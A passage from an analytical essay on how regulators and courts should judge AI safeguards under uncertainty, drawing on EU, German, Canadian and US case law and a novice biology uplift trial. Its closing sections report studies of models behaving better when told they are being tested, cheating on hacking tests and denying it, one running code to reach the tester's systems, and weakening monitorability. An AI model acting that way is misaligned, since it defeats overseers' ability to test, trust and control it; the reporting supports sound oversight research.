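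Layers are most valuable when they fail in different ways. Anthropic found that its internal signals and its external filter each caught things the other missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer, in which Claude briefly assesses each conversation after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. As a filter, it would let many of these conversations through, but it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Its false alarms need not interrupt users, although they may lead someone to read a private conversation.

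A regulator therefore has to compare whole packages of safeguards. It cannot test every package, because even six safeguards that are either on or off can be combined in 64 ways. It could instead ask the developer to test its current package, then versions with one layer removed, replaced or set to a different strength. If removing a layer makes no difference, that layer may be unnecessary, but the developer should test the smaller package again before removing anything else. Two identical filters will each appear unnecessary while the other is running, so a regulator that relied on the first round of results could approve removing both.

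## How is necessity judged when the risk is uncertain?

Tests can measure how many misuse attempts a filter stops, but not how often people will try to cause a disaster or how many would die if an attempt succeeded. Regulators of antibiotics, pesticides and asbestos have faced the same kind of uncertainty, as did governments early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts have often let them act before the evidence was complete. Courts differ more over what the authorities must check first, and over which side should lose the case when nobody knows whether a milder measure would work as well.

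### Likelihood, severity and effectiveness

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion. If that chance is 0.01% without the safeguard, the safeguard saves $500,000 a year on average, far less than it costs. If the chance is 1%, it saves $50 million, five times its cost. The safeguard breaks even at 0.2%.

The same thing happens if the regulator is unsure how bad the accident would be or how well the safeguard works. Each row below varies one figure and keeps the others at a 0.3% yearly chance of an accident, a loss of $10 billion and a safeguard that halves that chance.

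| What the regulator does not know | Possible range | Yearly benefit | Where the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely the accident is | 0.01% to 1% | $0.5 million to $50 million | 0.2% |
| How bad it would be | $1 billion to $100 billion | $1.5 million to $150 million | About $6.7 billion |
| How much of the chance the safeguard removes | 5% to 90% | $1.5 million to $27 million | About 33% |

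More research helps the regulator decide only if it moves the whole range to one side of the flipping point. A study that narrowed the chance to between 0.3% and 1% would do that, but one that narrowed it to between 0.1% and 0.3% would not, even though its estimate would be more precise.

Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how plausible each one is. If 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible, the average benefit is about $25 million and the safeguard is worth buying. If the lower figure is nine times as plausible, the average benefit is about $5.5 million and the safeguard isn't worth buying. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights*, the legal scholar Labelle Eastaugh reserves the word "uncertainty" for cases where the evidence does not support confident odds, which excludes a coin toss, whose odds are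 known.

Likelihood and severity matter less at the necessity step than at the balancing step. Suppose an alternative safeguard costs $4 million and also halves the chance of the accident. It is the better choice whether that chance is 0.01% or 1%, because both safeguards address the same danger and the regulator only needs to know how well each one works. But if the alternative might reduce the chance by anywhere from 30% to 60%, someone has to decide whether it counts as equally effective, and the courts have given different answers.

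### What the precautionary principle allows

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious risk before the science is settled. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when it applies. Someone must first identify a possible harmful effect, and scientists must evaluate it as fully as they can. If they still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty, politicians decide whether to act. They may decide to do nothing, or only to fund more research.

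If officials act, the usual limits still apply. The Commission tells them to consider less restrictive alternatives that give equivalent protection, to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and not to aim for zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response. The principle therefore lowers the proof of danger that officials need, but they must still judge whether a measure is necessary.

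Other versions of the principle go much further. Labelle Eastaugh uses a scale devised by Richard Stewart, another legal scholar:

- Doubt does not prevent the state from regulating.
- If the state regulates, it must keep the activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm, with a margin of safety.
- The state must require the best available technology unless the company shows that there is no meaningful risk.
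- The state must ban the activity unless the company shows that there is no meaningful risk.

The Commission's version is close to the mildest of these. Research for the European Parliament (EPRS, 2015) found that most experts do not think the precautionary principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. The strictest version would probably ban all frontier models, because no developer can show that a model that can write software and answer biology questions carries no meaningful risk of misuse.

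### Antibiotics in animal feed

*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains the leading EU case, *Pfizer* (T-13/99). In December 1998 the Council withdrew permission for four antibiotics that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, and that related medicines would then stop working.

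Nobody had established whether this danger was real or how serious it was. Danish doctors were not yet using the related medicines. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study in live rats that gave new evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee thought the study added nothing.

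The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on "mere conjecture". They needed a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, with enough evidence to conclude that there was a risk. The judges also noted that resistance is virtually irreversible, so waiting for the harm to appear would have defeated the purpose of acting early.

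The Council could protect medicines that Danish doctors might need later, and by the same reasoning an AI regulator could presumably act against a kind of misuse that has not happened yet. The regulator would need evidence for the steps leading to harm, such as tests showing that the model corrects the mistakes that usually stop amateurs, because a frightening story without such evidence would be conjecture.

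### Two pesticide judgments on one day

In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through a plant into its pollen and nectar, because of the risk to bees. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions, which were a considerable burden. EUbusiness reports that Syngenta claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation.

In *Bayer CropScience v Commission*, decided on 17 May 2018, the General Court of the European Union upheld restrictions on insecticides that the EU had already approved. Because of that earlier approval, the Commission had to show that the insecticides no longer met the conditions for approval. It could do this with solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about their safety, without resolving the scientific uncertainty. The EU's highest court dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

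On the same day, the General Court largely annulled restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by BASF. According to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact. It had ignored its own 2000 communication, under which officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. A related sales ban survived because BASF did not itself sell treated seeds and the ban did not directly concern it, according to Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*.

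The Commission lost to BASF over its restrictions on fipronil because it had not examined how they would affect others. BASF did not have to prove that fipronil was safe for bees. The duty to examine this is not very demanding, since in Bayer's case it was enough that the Commission had informed itself about the likely good and bad effects. But if the AI Office ordered a stricter virus filter without asking how many biologists it would block, it could lose for the same reason, even if the danger from viruses was serious.

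### Curfews and closed borders

In April 2021 Germany's parliament passed a law known as the federal emergency brake. If a district had more than 100 new weekly coronavirus infections per 100,000 residents for three days in a row, people there generally had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and members of a household could meet only one other person at a time. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld these rules in an order of 19 November 2021.

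The judges accepted that nobody could say exactly how many infections a curfew would prevent. Where the science was unsettled, parliament could rely on a reasonable assessment of the information it had. A prediction that later proved wrong did not make the law unsuitable from the start. But if the law's original assumptions stopped holding, it could become unconstitutional from that point on.

When assessing necessity, the judges counted a milder alternative only if it was clearly as effective in every respect, which gave parliament the benefit of the doubt. In the earlier example, the rival safeguard might reduce the chance of harm by 30% or by 60%, so it would not count, and the government could keep the more expensive one.

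That rule has a drawback, because a government that doesn't study the alternatives won't find one that is clearly as good. The Court partly addressed this in a companion order on school closures, issued the same day. Under that order, the longer a restriction lasts, the less the state can rely on gaps in its knowledge that it could have filled.

Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar result in February 2026. In May 2020 Newfoundland and Labrador refused entry to Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia and whose mother had just died. BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, reports that the province let her in ten days later. She argued that the travel ban violated her right to move within Canada. All the judges agreed that the ban violated this right and that the province had justified the violation. The Supreme Court of Canada's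 *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), a summary by the Court's staff, explains that the majority considered the rising case numbers, the deaths and the limited scientific certainty at the time.

The province and several others asked the Court to make the precautionary principle part of the *Oakes* test. The majority refused because the test already left room for precautionary concerns and for considerable deference when the evidence is inconclusive. According to BLG, the majority also said several times that courts should not judge emergency decisions with hindsight.

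Labelle Eastaugh had given a good reason for refusing before the Court ruled. If the state has a duty to act whenever a danger is uncertain, fulfilling that duty becomes a legitimate aim, and any measure that reduces the danger is connected to that aim. If the duty is strict enough, the measure would also pass the necessity step, because nothing milder would fulfil the duty. The government could then justify the restriction by naming the principle, without showing why this measure was better than another. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it answered every objection by citing precaution.

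### How a necessity rule helped defeat an asbestos ban

In 1989, after about ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral whose fibres cause cancer when inhaled. The ban was to take effect in stages, but a federal appeals court threw out most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v EPA* (1991).

The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed the EPA to act against unreasonable risks, but only with the "least burdensome" requirements that gave adequate protection. The agency had mainly compared its ban with doing nothing. The court held that it should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, weighing the costs and benefits of each, until it found one that protected people adequately. The EPA lost even though it had stronger evidence of harm than the Council had when it won. Scientists understood the danger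 of asbestos in 1989 far better than they understood resistance from animal feed in 1998.

The EPA had problems besides the "least burdensome" rule. The court estimated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives. The EPA had also not properly examined whether the substitutes were dangerous, for example whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would have more crashes. A court applying an ordinary balancing test might have objected to both.

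But because the EPA had to work through every milder option first, it barely used this power against existing chemicals for the next 25 years. Congress removed the words "least burdensome" in 2016. The agency now decides first, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must impose requirements strong enough to remove that risk, considering costs and alternatives as far as practicable when choosing them. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States.

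Congress therefore kept the comparison of alternatives but stopped requiring the agency to rule out every milder one. An AI regulator needs similar relief because it cannot test every possible package of safeguards, and a developer could always point to one it hadn't tested. It would be fairer to make the developer name the milder package it prefers and supply some evidence that it works as well. The regulator would then have to respond to that evidence.

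### Precaution in the Code of Practice

Companies that sign the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk (recital (g)). The recital's only guidance on applying the principle is that companies should take account of trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify risks. This helps a company decide which risks to look for, but not how strong its safety measures, such as filters, should be.

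The safety margin has more practical effect. Under Measure 4.1, a company's criteria for acceptable risk must leave room for error. The company must consider that a model may improve after testing, that the tests may not have shown its full ability, and that users may get around the safeguards.

Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can answer 60 of 100 difficult questions about laboratory problems. Its earlier models typically gained ten points in the months after release, as users found better ways to question them. If the company added safeguards only when a model scored 60, it would often be too late. Adding them at 50 would allow for how much its tests had underestimated earlier models. A margin based on past errors is much easier to defend than one chosen because it sounded cautious.

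Safety margins also multiply when a company applies one to each estimate. If it triples its estimates of how likely an attack is, how much damage the attack would do and how often it would get past the filter, the estimated risk becomes 27 times as high. In its communication, the Commission warns that a series of worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk, though it accepts that they give some assurance against underestimating it. A regulator should therefore ask for the company's best estimate as well as its cautious one, to see how large the total margin is.

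### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It described the step as precautionary and provisional.

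The package included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters aimed narrowly at these weapons. Anthropic did not apply the package to the less capable Sonnet 4, released the same day, and ruled out the need for the next level of protection.

A regulator should need less evidence of danger to ask for a safeguard that burdens people less. "We cannot rule it out" is a very low threshold for acting, and it would be a poor reason to ban a model but a much better reason to add a narrow filter. The first generation of Anthropic's filters refused few extra harmless requests, so even if they had proved unnecessary, they would have burdened most users little.

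Anthropic has since developed cheaper and more precise filters, although Fable 5 launched with a much broader block on biology questions. In February 2026, Anthropic also rewrote the underlying policy. It promised regular public reports on risk but dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, so outsiders can no longer rely on that commitment.

### A trial with 153 novices

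Five weeks after the release of Opus 4, an experiment began to test the kind of help that Anthropic had been worried about. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Anthropic's Opus 4 series. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured the danger of the models without those safeguards.

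The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

The trial was too small to show that AI did not help. So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

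Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they planned.

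The trial does not show that Anthropic's caution in May 2025 was unjustified. Under the German judges' approach, the decision had to be reasonable given the information available then, and the trial had not yet started. The trial's results also do not rule out a substantial effect.

Suppose that without AI the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident is 0.1%, and that AI raises this chance by the same proportion as it raises success on a laboratory task. The second assumption is crude, because a disaster involves more than laboratory work. Under these assumptions, a filter that removes half of the added risk would be worth $2.1 million a year on the central estimate and $8.1 million at the top of the range, both less than its $10 million cost. No laboratory trial can settle which loss to use, and if the loss were $100 billion, the filter would be worth $21 million or $81 million, both more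 than it costs.

### What the trial can say about later models

A result from mid-2025 cannot show that a model released in late 2026 is safe, but it can still help a regulator by showing where novices got stuck.

Some of the obstacles were weaknesses of the models, which frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model may not make these mistakes. Other obstacles were weaknesses of the users, such as not knowing what to ask or not recognising a bad answer. Those could shrink as people get used to AI, or as models get better at asking what the user is trying to do.

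Manual skill may be harder for a chatbot to teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. If a new model can correct someone's technique from a video, even this obstacle may matter less. A regulator could test a new model on each of these problems before paying for another eight-week trial, similar to the tiered testing that Mougan and colleagues propose.

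The trial also left out people with more training, who can recognise a wrong answer and may benefit more from a right one. It did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which would make success harder for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. A developer who cited the trial to defend a weak filter on a 2026 model would have to explain why the results still applied despite these limits.

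### Setting a review date

When the evidence is poor, a regulator can order a safeguard for a limited time and review it later. Suppose the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident is either 0.01% or 1%, and the lower figure is nine times as likely to be right. A free study will reveal the right figure after a year. The regulator has three options.

| Plan | Average gain or loss over ten years |
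|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard for all ten years | Loss of $45.5 million |
| Use it during the study, then keep it only if the chance is 1% | Gain of $31.5 million |
| Wait for the study, then use it only if the chance is 1% | Gain of $36 million |

Most of the improvement comes from the study. A review date without new research would leave the regulator with the same doubt a year later. Using the safeguard in the meantime is worth the money only if the higher figure has more than about a 19% chance of being right. World Trade Organization rules on food safety require a country that restricts trade on incomplete evidence to look for better evidence as well as review the measure within a reasonable time.

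The Code requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident. The requirement to reassess sooner is more useful, because this technology can change a lot in 12 months. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's first biology filter within a couple of months.

Reviews can lead to stricter rules. The Council described its antibiotics ban as an interim measure, but the EU went on to ban all antibiotics for growth promotion from 2006. In April 2018, shortly before the Bayer judgment, national experts approved a plan to extend the neonicotinoid restrictions to all field crops. The evidence may well have justified both steps, but a developer told that a safeguard is "provisional" has reason to ask what result would end it. The regulator should put that in writing at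 the start.

Short-lived measures are also hard to challenge. Newfoundland lifted its travel ban before the Court of Appeal heard Taylor's case, and the court declined to rule because a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. The Supreme Court ruled almost six years after the province turned her away. An AI developer facing a six-month order would need a much faster way to contest it.

### Choosing measures that can be undone

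Reversible measures are most attractive when the harm they guard against is irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can loosen a filter in a day if the filter turns out to be too strict, but nobody can recall instructions for making a virus once the wrong person has them. If being too strict and being too lax would otherwise be about equally bad, it makes sense to start strict and relax later.

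The same reasoning justifies asking for more evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot add a filter to those copies or withdraw them. A regulator could first allow access through the developer's service, and permit publication only after a period of testing and monitored use. The delay burdens researchers who need the weights, so the regulator would have to consider giving some of them earlier access.

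Calling a measure reversible can understate the harm it does. If a filter blocks a vaccine researcher for six months, switching it off does not recover the lost time. A start-up that has to delay its only product may close. Limiting release also does not prevent harm during development, such as the break-ins of summer 2026.

### Who has to remove the doubt?

The last option is to make the developer prove that its model is safe enough. EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle* explains that European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, whose makers must do the scientific work before selling them. For other products, the EU can shift the burden of proof to the producer only case by case.

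There is a good case for treating frontier developers as another exception. If the regulator had to prove the danger, a developer would benefit from not running the tests that might reveal it.

However, the regulator has to say what would count as proof. Demanding evidence that a model gives no meaningful help to an attacker would be close to a ban, because no trial can exclude every small effect. Even a more modest demand can require a large, slow trial. By a rough calculation from Hong and colleagues' success rates, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as in their trial. It would take months to recruit and run, and the developer might have a new model before it ended.

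A better rule would require the developer to rule out an effect of a stated size, using the best tests it can finish before release. If it could not, it would have to add safeguards as if the effect were real, and could remove them once it had better evidence. The stated size should be smaller where one success could kill many people. A company selling a coding assistant with little knowledge of biology could meet the rule with a short test, while the developer of a model that outperforms virologists would have to keep its filter until it could show the filter was unnecessary.

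## How far should technical experts be trusted to decide?

If a developer has to rule out an effect of a stated size, a lot depends on who designs the test, runs it and interprets the results. The developer's own engineers usually do most of that work. Outside experts may check part of it for the regulator, the regulator decides, and a court may later review the decision. At each stage, someone has to decide how much to defer to people who know the technology better. In law, deference means accepting another body's judgment, within limits, instead of deciding the matter afresh.

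### A microscope from Japan

EU judges usually overturn a complex technical decision only for a manifest error, meaning a mistake they can see without redoing the technical work. They also check how the authority reached its decision, which mattered a great deal in a dispute over an electron microscope.

The Technical University of Munich imported a microscope from Japan for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Such instruments were free of customs duty unless someone in the European Community made one of equivalent scientific value. German customs officials first let the microscope in free, then demanded DM 31,110 in duty. In 1983 the Commission, following the advice of a group of experts, decided that Philips made an equivalent.

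In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice accepted that the European Commission needs a "power of appraisal" when it makes complex technical evaluations. But the court held that this power makes procedural guarantees even more important. The Commission must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned state their views, and give adequate reasons.

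The Commission had failed on all three counts. It admitted that it always followed the experts because it had no other source of information. Yet nothing showed that these experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or had asked anyone who did. The university had no chance to explain its research to the experts. The Commission's written reasons repeated the wording of an earlier decision. The Court declared the Commission's decision invalid without having to decide whether the Philips microscope was as good as the Japanese one.

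Mougan and colleagues, whose method for judging AI evaluations relies on regulators having some discretion, cite this case and quote its sentence about the power of appraisal. But the judges set out the three duties in the next paragraph, and the AI Office would have to fulfil them too. Suppose the Office orders the company with the weak virus filter to install a stronger one. If all the Office's advisers were machine-learning researchers and none had asked a virologist which questions are dangerous, a court could annul the order even though the filter was weak.

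Judges also check the evidence. The European Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the world's leading maker of drinks cartons, and Sidel, a maker of equipment for plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottling equipment. A lower court annulled the veto, and the Commission appealed and lost, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005).

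The judgment in *Tetra Laval* leaves the European Commission a margin of discretion in economic matters, but judges must still check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Court wanted especially good evidence because the Commission was predicting harm through a chain of causes that was only "dimly discernible". Predictions about the misuse of AI models often depend on chains that are at least as hard to see.

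*Intensity of Judicial Review of the European Central Banks's Supervisory Decisions* (2019) finds that EU judges have gradually become less deferential to administrators. Judges need not defer to the European Commission on AI Act fines, because Article 101(5) gives them "unlimited jurisdiction". But they would need their own view of how serious the developer's failure was to change the amount.

### The central bank's bond purchases

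In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accused the EU's highest court of deferring so much to the European Central Bank (ECB) that the proportionality test no longer meant anything. The dispute had begun in September 2012, during the euro crisis, when the ECB announced it was ready to buy the government bonds of struggling eurozone countries. Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and others argued that this was economic policy, which the EU treaties mostly leave to member states, rather than monetary policy. The German judges were inclined to agree but asked the EU court first.

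In *Gauweiler* (2015), the EU court upheld the programme. The court gave the ECB broad discretion because the bank had to make technical choices and complex forecasts, but repeated the requirement from *TU München* to examine the matter carefully and give adequate reasons. Economists disagreed about the programme, but the judges did not think this proved a manifest error. The German court accepted the ruling in 2016 despite serious objections.

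The next case concerned a much larger programme, which the ECB actually carried out. From March 2015 the ECB and the national central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation towards a target of just under 2%. By the end of 2018 they had bought more than €2 trillion worth. In *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018), the European Court of Justice again found no manifest error and held that the purchases did not go manifestly beyond what was necessary to raise inflation.

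On 5 May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling, which it called incomprehensible. The purchases had lowered interest rates across the economy, which affected savings, pensions, house prices, government debt and the survival of failing companies. The EU judges had not required the ECB to weigh these effects against its inflation target. The German court held in its headnotes that judges "may not simply accept positions asserted by the European Central Bank" when fundamental interests of member states are at stake (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2020). It objected to combining broad discretion for the bank with limited judicial review.

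Nicolaides (2020), in *An Assessment of the Judgment*, quotes the German judges' finding that the European Central Bank (ECB) had "neither assessed nor substantiated" the proportionality of its measures. The judges gave the ECB three months to do so. If it did not, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the measures.

The crisis ended quickly. According to *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy making*, the ECB's Governing Council discussed the programme's proportionality in June 2020 and let the Bundesbank pass several confidential documents to the German government, which could share them with parliament. In July, parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 for defying the EU court, but dropped it that December after the German government promised to respect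 the primacy of EU law.

Anagnostaras (2021), in *Activating Ultra Vires Review*, argues that the German court misunderstood both the role of proportionality in EU law and how strictly EU judges should apply it. Here the principle divided powers between the EU and its member states, whereas German judges were used to applying it to burdens on individuals. A practical objection is also that if the courts of 27 countries could each reject EU rulings they thought badly reasoned, EU law would soon differ from country to country.

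The German court still had a good point about the review itself. If judges look only for obvious mistakes in how a measure serves its aim, and nobody has to weigh the side effects, they are not balancing anything, even if the judgment uses the word.

### Knowing more and answering to voters

A court may defer to officials because they know more, or because they answer to an elected parliament. In *Shvidler*, the British case on sanctions against Russia, judges disagreed about how much deference either reason justifies.

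Four of five UK Supreme Court judges upheld the worldwide freeze on Eugene Shvidler's assets. They held that ministers had special constitutional responsibilities for responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and "superior institutional competence" to judge whether sanctions would help. The government had to show only that the freeze made some plausible contribution, and the majority accepted that it would send a signal to others close to the Russian elite. But the judges insisted that a court must assess proportionality for itself, while giving weight to the ministers' views.

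Lord Leggatt dissented on Shvidler, though he agreed that the government could detain the yacht in the London docks. He thought the government had failed to show that freezing Shvidler's assets was rationally connected to the aim of the sanctions. He also argued that judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government's view that it has struck a fair balance, because the government naturally favours the collective interest and a court is independent.

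*The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025), a legal commentary from Public Law for Everyone, argues that the dissent is somewhat unfair because the majority did assess the balance itself. But it adds that expertise would be a strange reason to defer on that balance. Weighing one man's liberty against a country's foreign policy is not a technical exercise, so any deference there has to rest on democratic responsibility.

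The AI Office's staff know far more about models than most judges do. That is a good reason to accept their finding that a filter stops 95 attacks in 100, but a weaker reason to accept their view of how many students it is acceptable to block in order to stop those attacks. On that second question, the staff can at least say that elected lawmakers gave the Commission its task, while a developer's engineers have no such mandate, however much they know.

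### Facts and law in the United States

American courts separate questions of fact, on which they often defer, from questions about what a statute means, on which they no longer do.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would release nothing harmful into the environment, although no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). It held that judges must generally defer most when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The agency had also disclosed the uncertainty, and other figures it used probably overstated the harm. The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its nuclear power stations, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

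In *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen objected to paying for government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide where that discretion ends and whether the agency used it rationally.

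In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court said judges should still give agencies "substantial deference" on how detailed and how broad an environmental report should be. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after a report of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court faulted the board for not studying the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

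Suppose Congress lets a regulator block models that pose an "unreasonable" risk of a cyberattack. A court would decide for itself whether "cyberattack" includes a model breaking out of its developer's test. The court would probably accept the regulator's finding that the model can do this, provided the regulator explained its evidence. Whether the risk is unreasonable is partly a legal question and partly a factual one, and the court's deference on it would depend on how clearly Congress had left that decision to the regulator.

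### Choosing independent evaluators

The AI Act gives the Commission a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, help to develop tests and advise on which models pose systemic risk, but it does not make regulatory decisions. In *Pfizer*, EU judges gave a good reason for limiting experts to advice when they noted that scientific committees have no democratic legitimacy. They let the Council depart from the committees' advice if the Council gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

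The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Under its implementing regulation, it must consider whether an evaluator shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also look at the evaluator's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and at earlier evaluations for the Commission. An evaluator who depends on the Commission for work might be reluctant to disappoint it.

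None of these links automatically disqualifies anyone. A complete ban would be hard to apply because many people who can test a frontier model learned how by working for or alongside a developer. The developer may object to an evaluator, but the Commission can end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the evaluator does not qualify. This stops developers from having evaluators removed just for being strict.

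The rules require evaluators to be independent only during their appointment, so an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer the following year has a reason to be lenient. By contrast, a developer's outside lawyers and technical experts who have seen confidential documents in the Commission's file must tell the Commission if they join the developer within three years of the investigation's end. The Commission would be wise to put a similar duty in evaluators' contracts.

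The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without advertising. That saves time in an emergency, but the person who raised the alarm about a model could then also decide whether the alarm was justified. It would be better to give the evaluation to someone else.

Outside evaluators who work by agreement with a company have much less power. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the nonprofit research lab's staff will spend six weeks from early December 2026 reviewing some of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

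Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. That makes the report more useful to a regulator than a certificate with no details. But a regulator investigating the break-ins of summer 2026 would especially want to know about internal models, and it would have to use its own powers to get that information.

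### Models that notice the test

Developers know their models best, but they also lose the most if a test goes badly. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which is now a problem even for an honest developer.

The evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests measured how models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

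A small experiment on another company's model suggests the opposite. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in an environment designed to tempt it. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative, but this pattern should worry a regulator most, because a model that behaves better when told it is being tested would look safest to the people checking it.

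The problem also affects Chinese companies' models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated.

Models may also cheat on tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave five of them hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A configuration mistake had made one test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection program may miss some cases. A high score on a hacking test can therefore result from finding the answers rather than from skill at hacking.

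### Harder to monitor

Developers also rely on monitors, which are programs that watch what a model does and stop it before it causes harm. Often the monitor is another AI model that reads the first one's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

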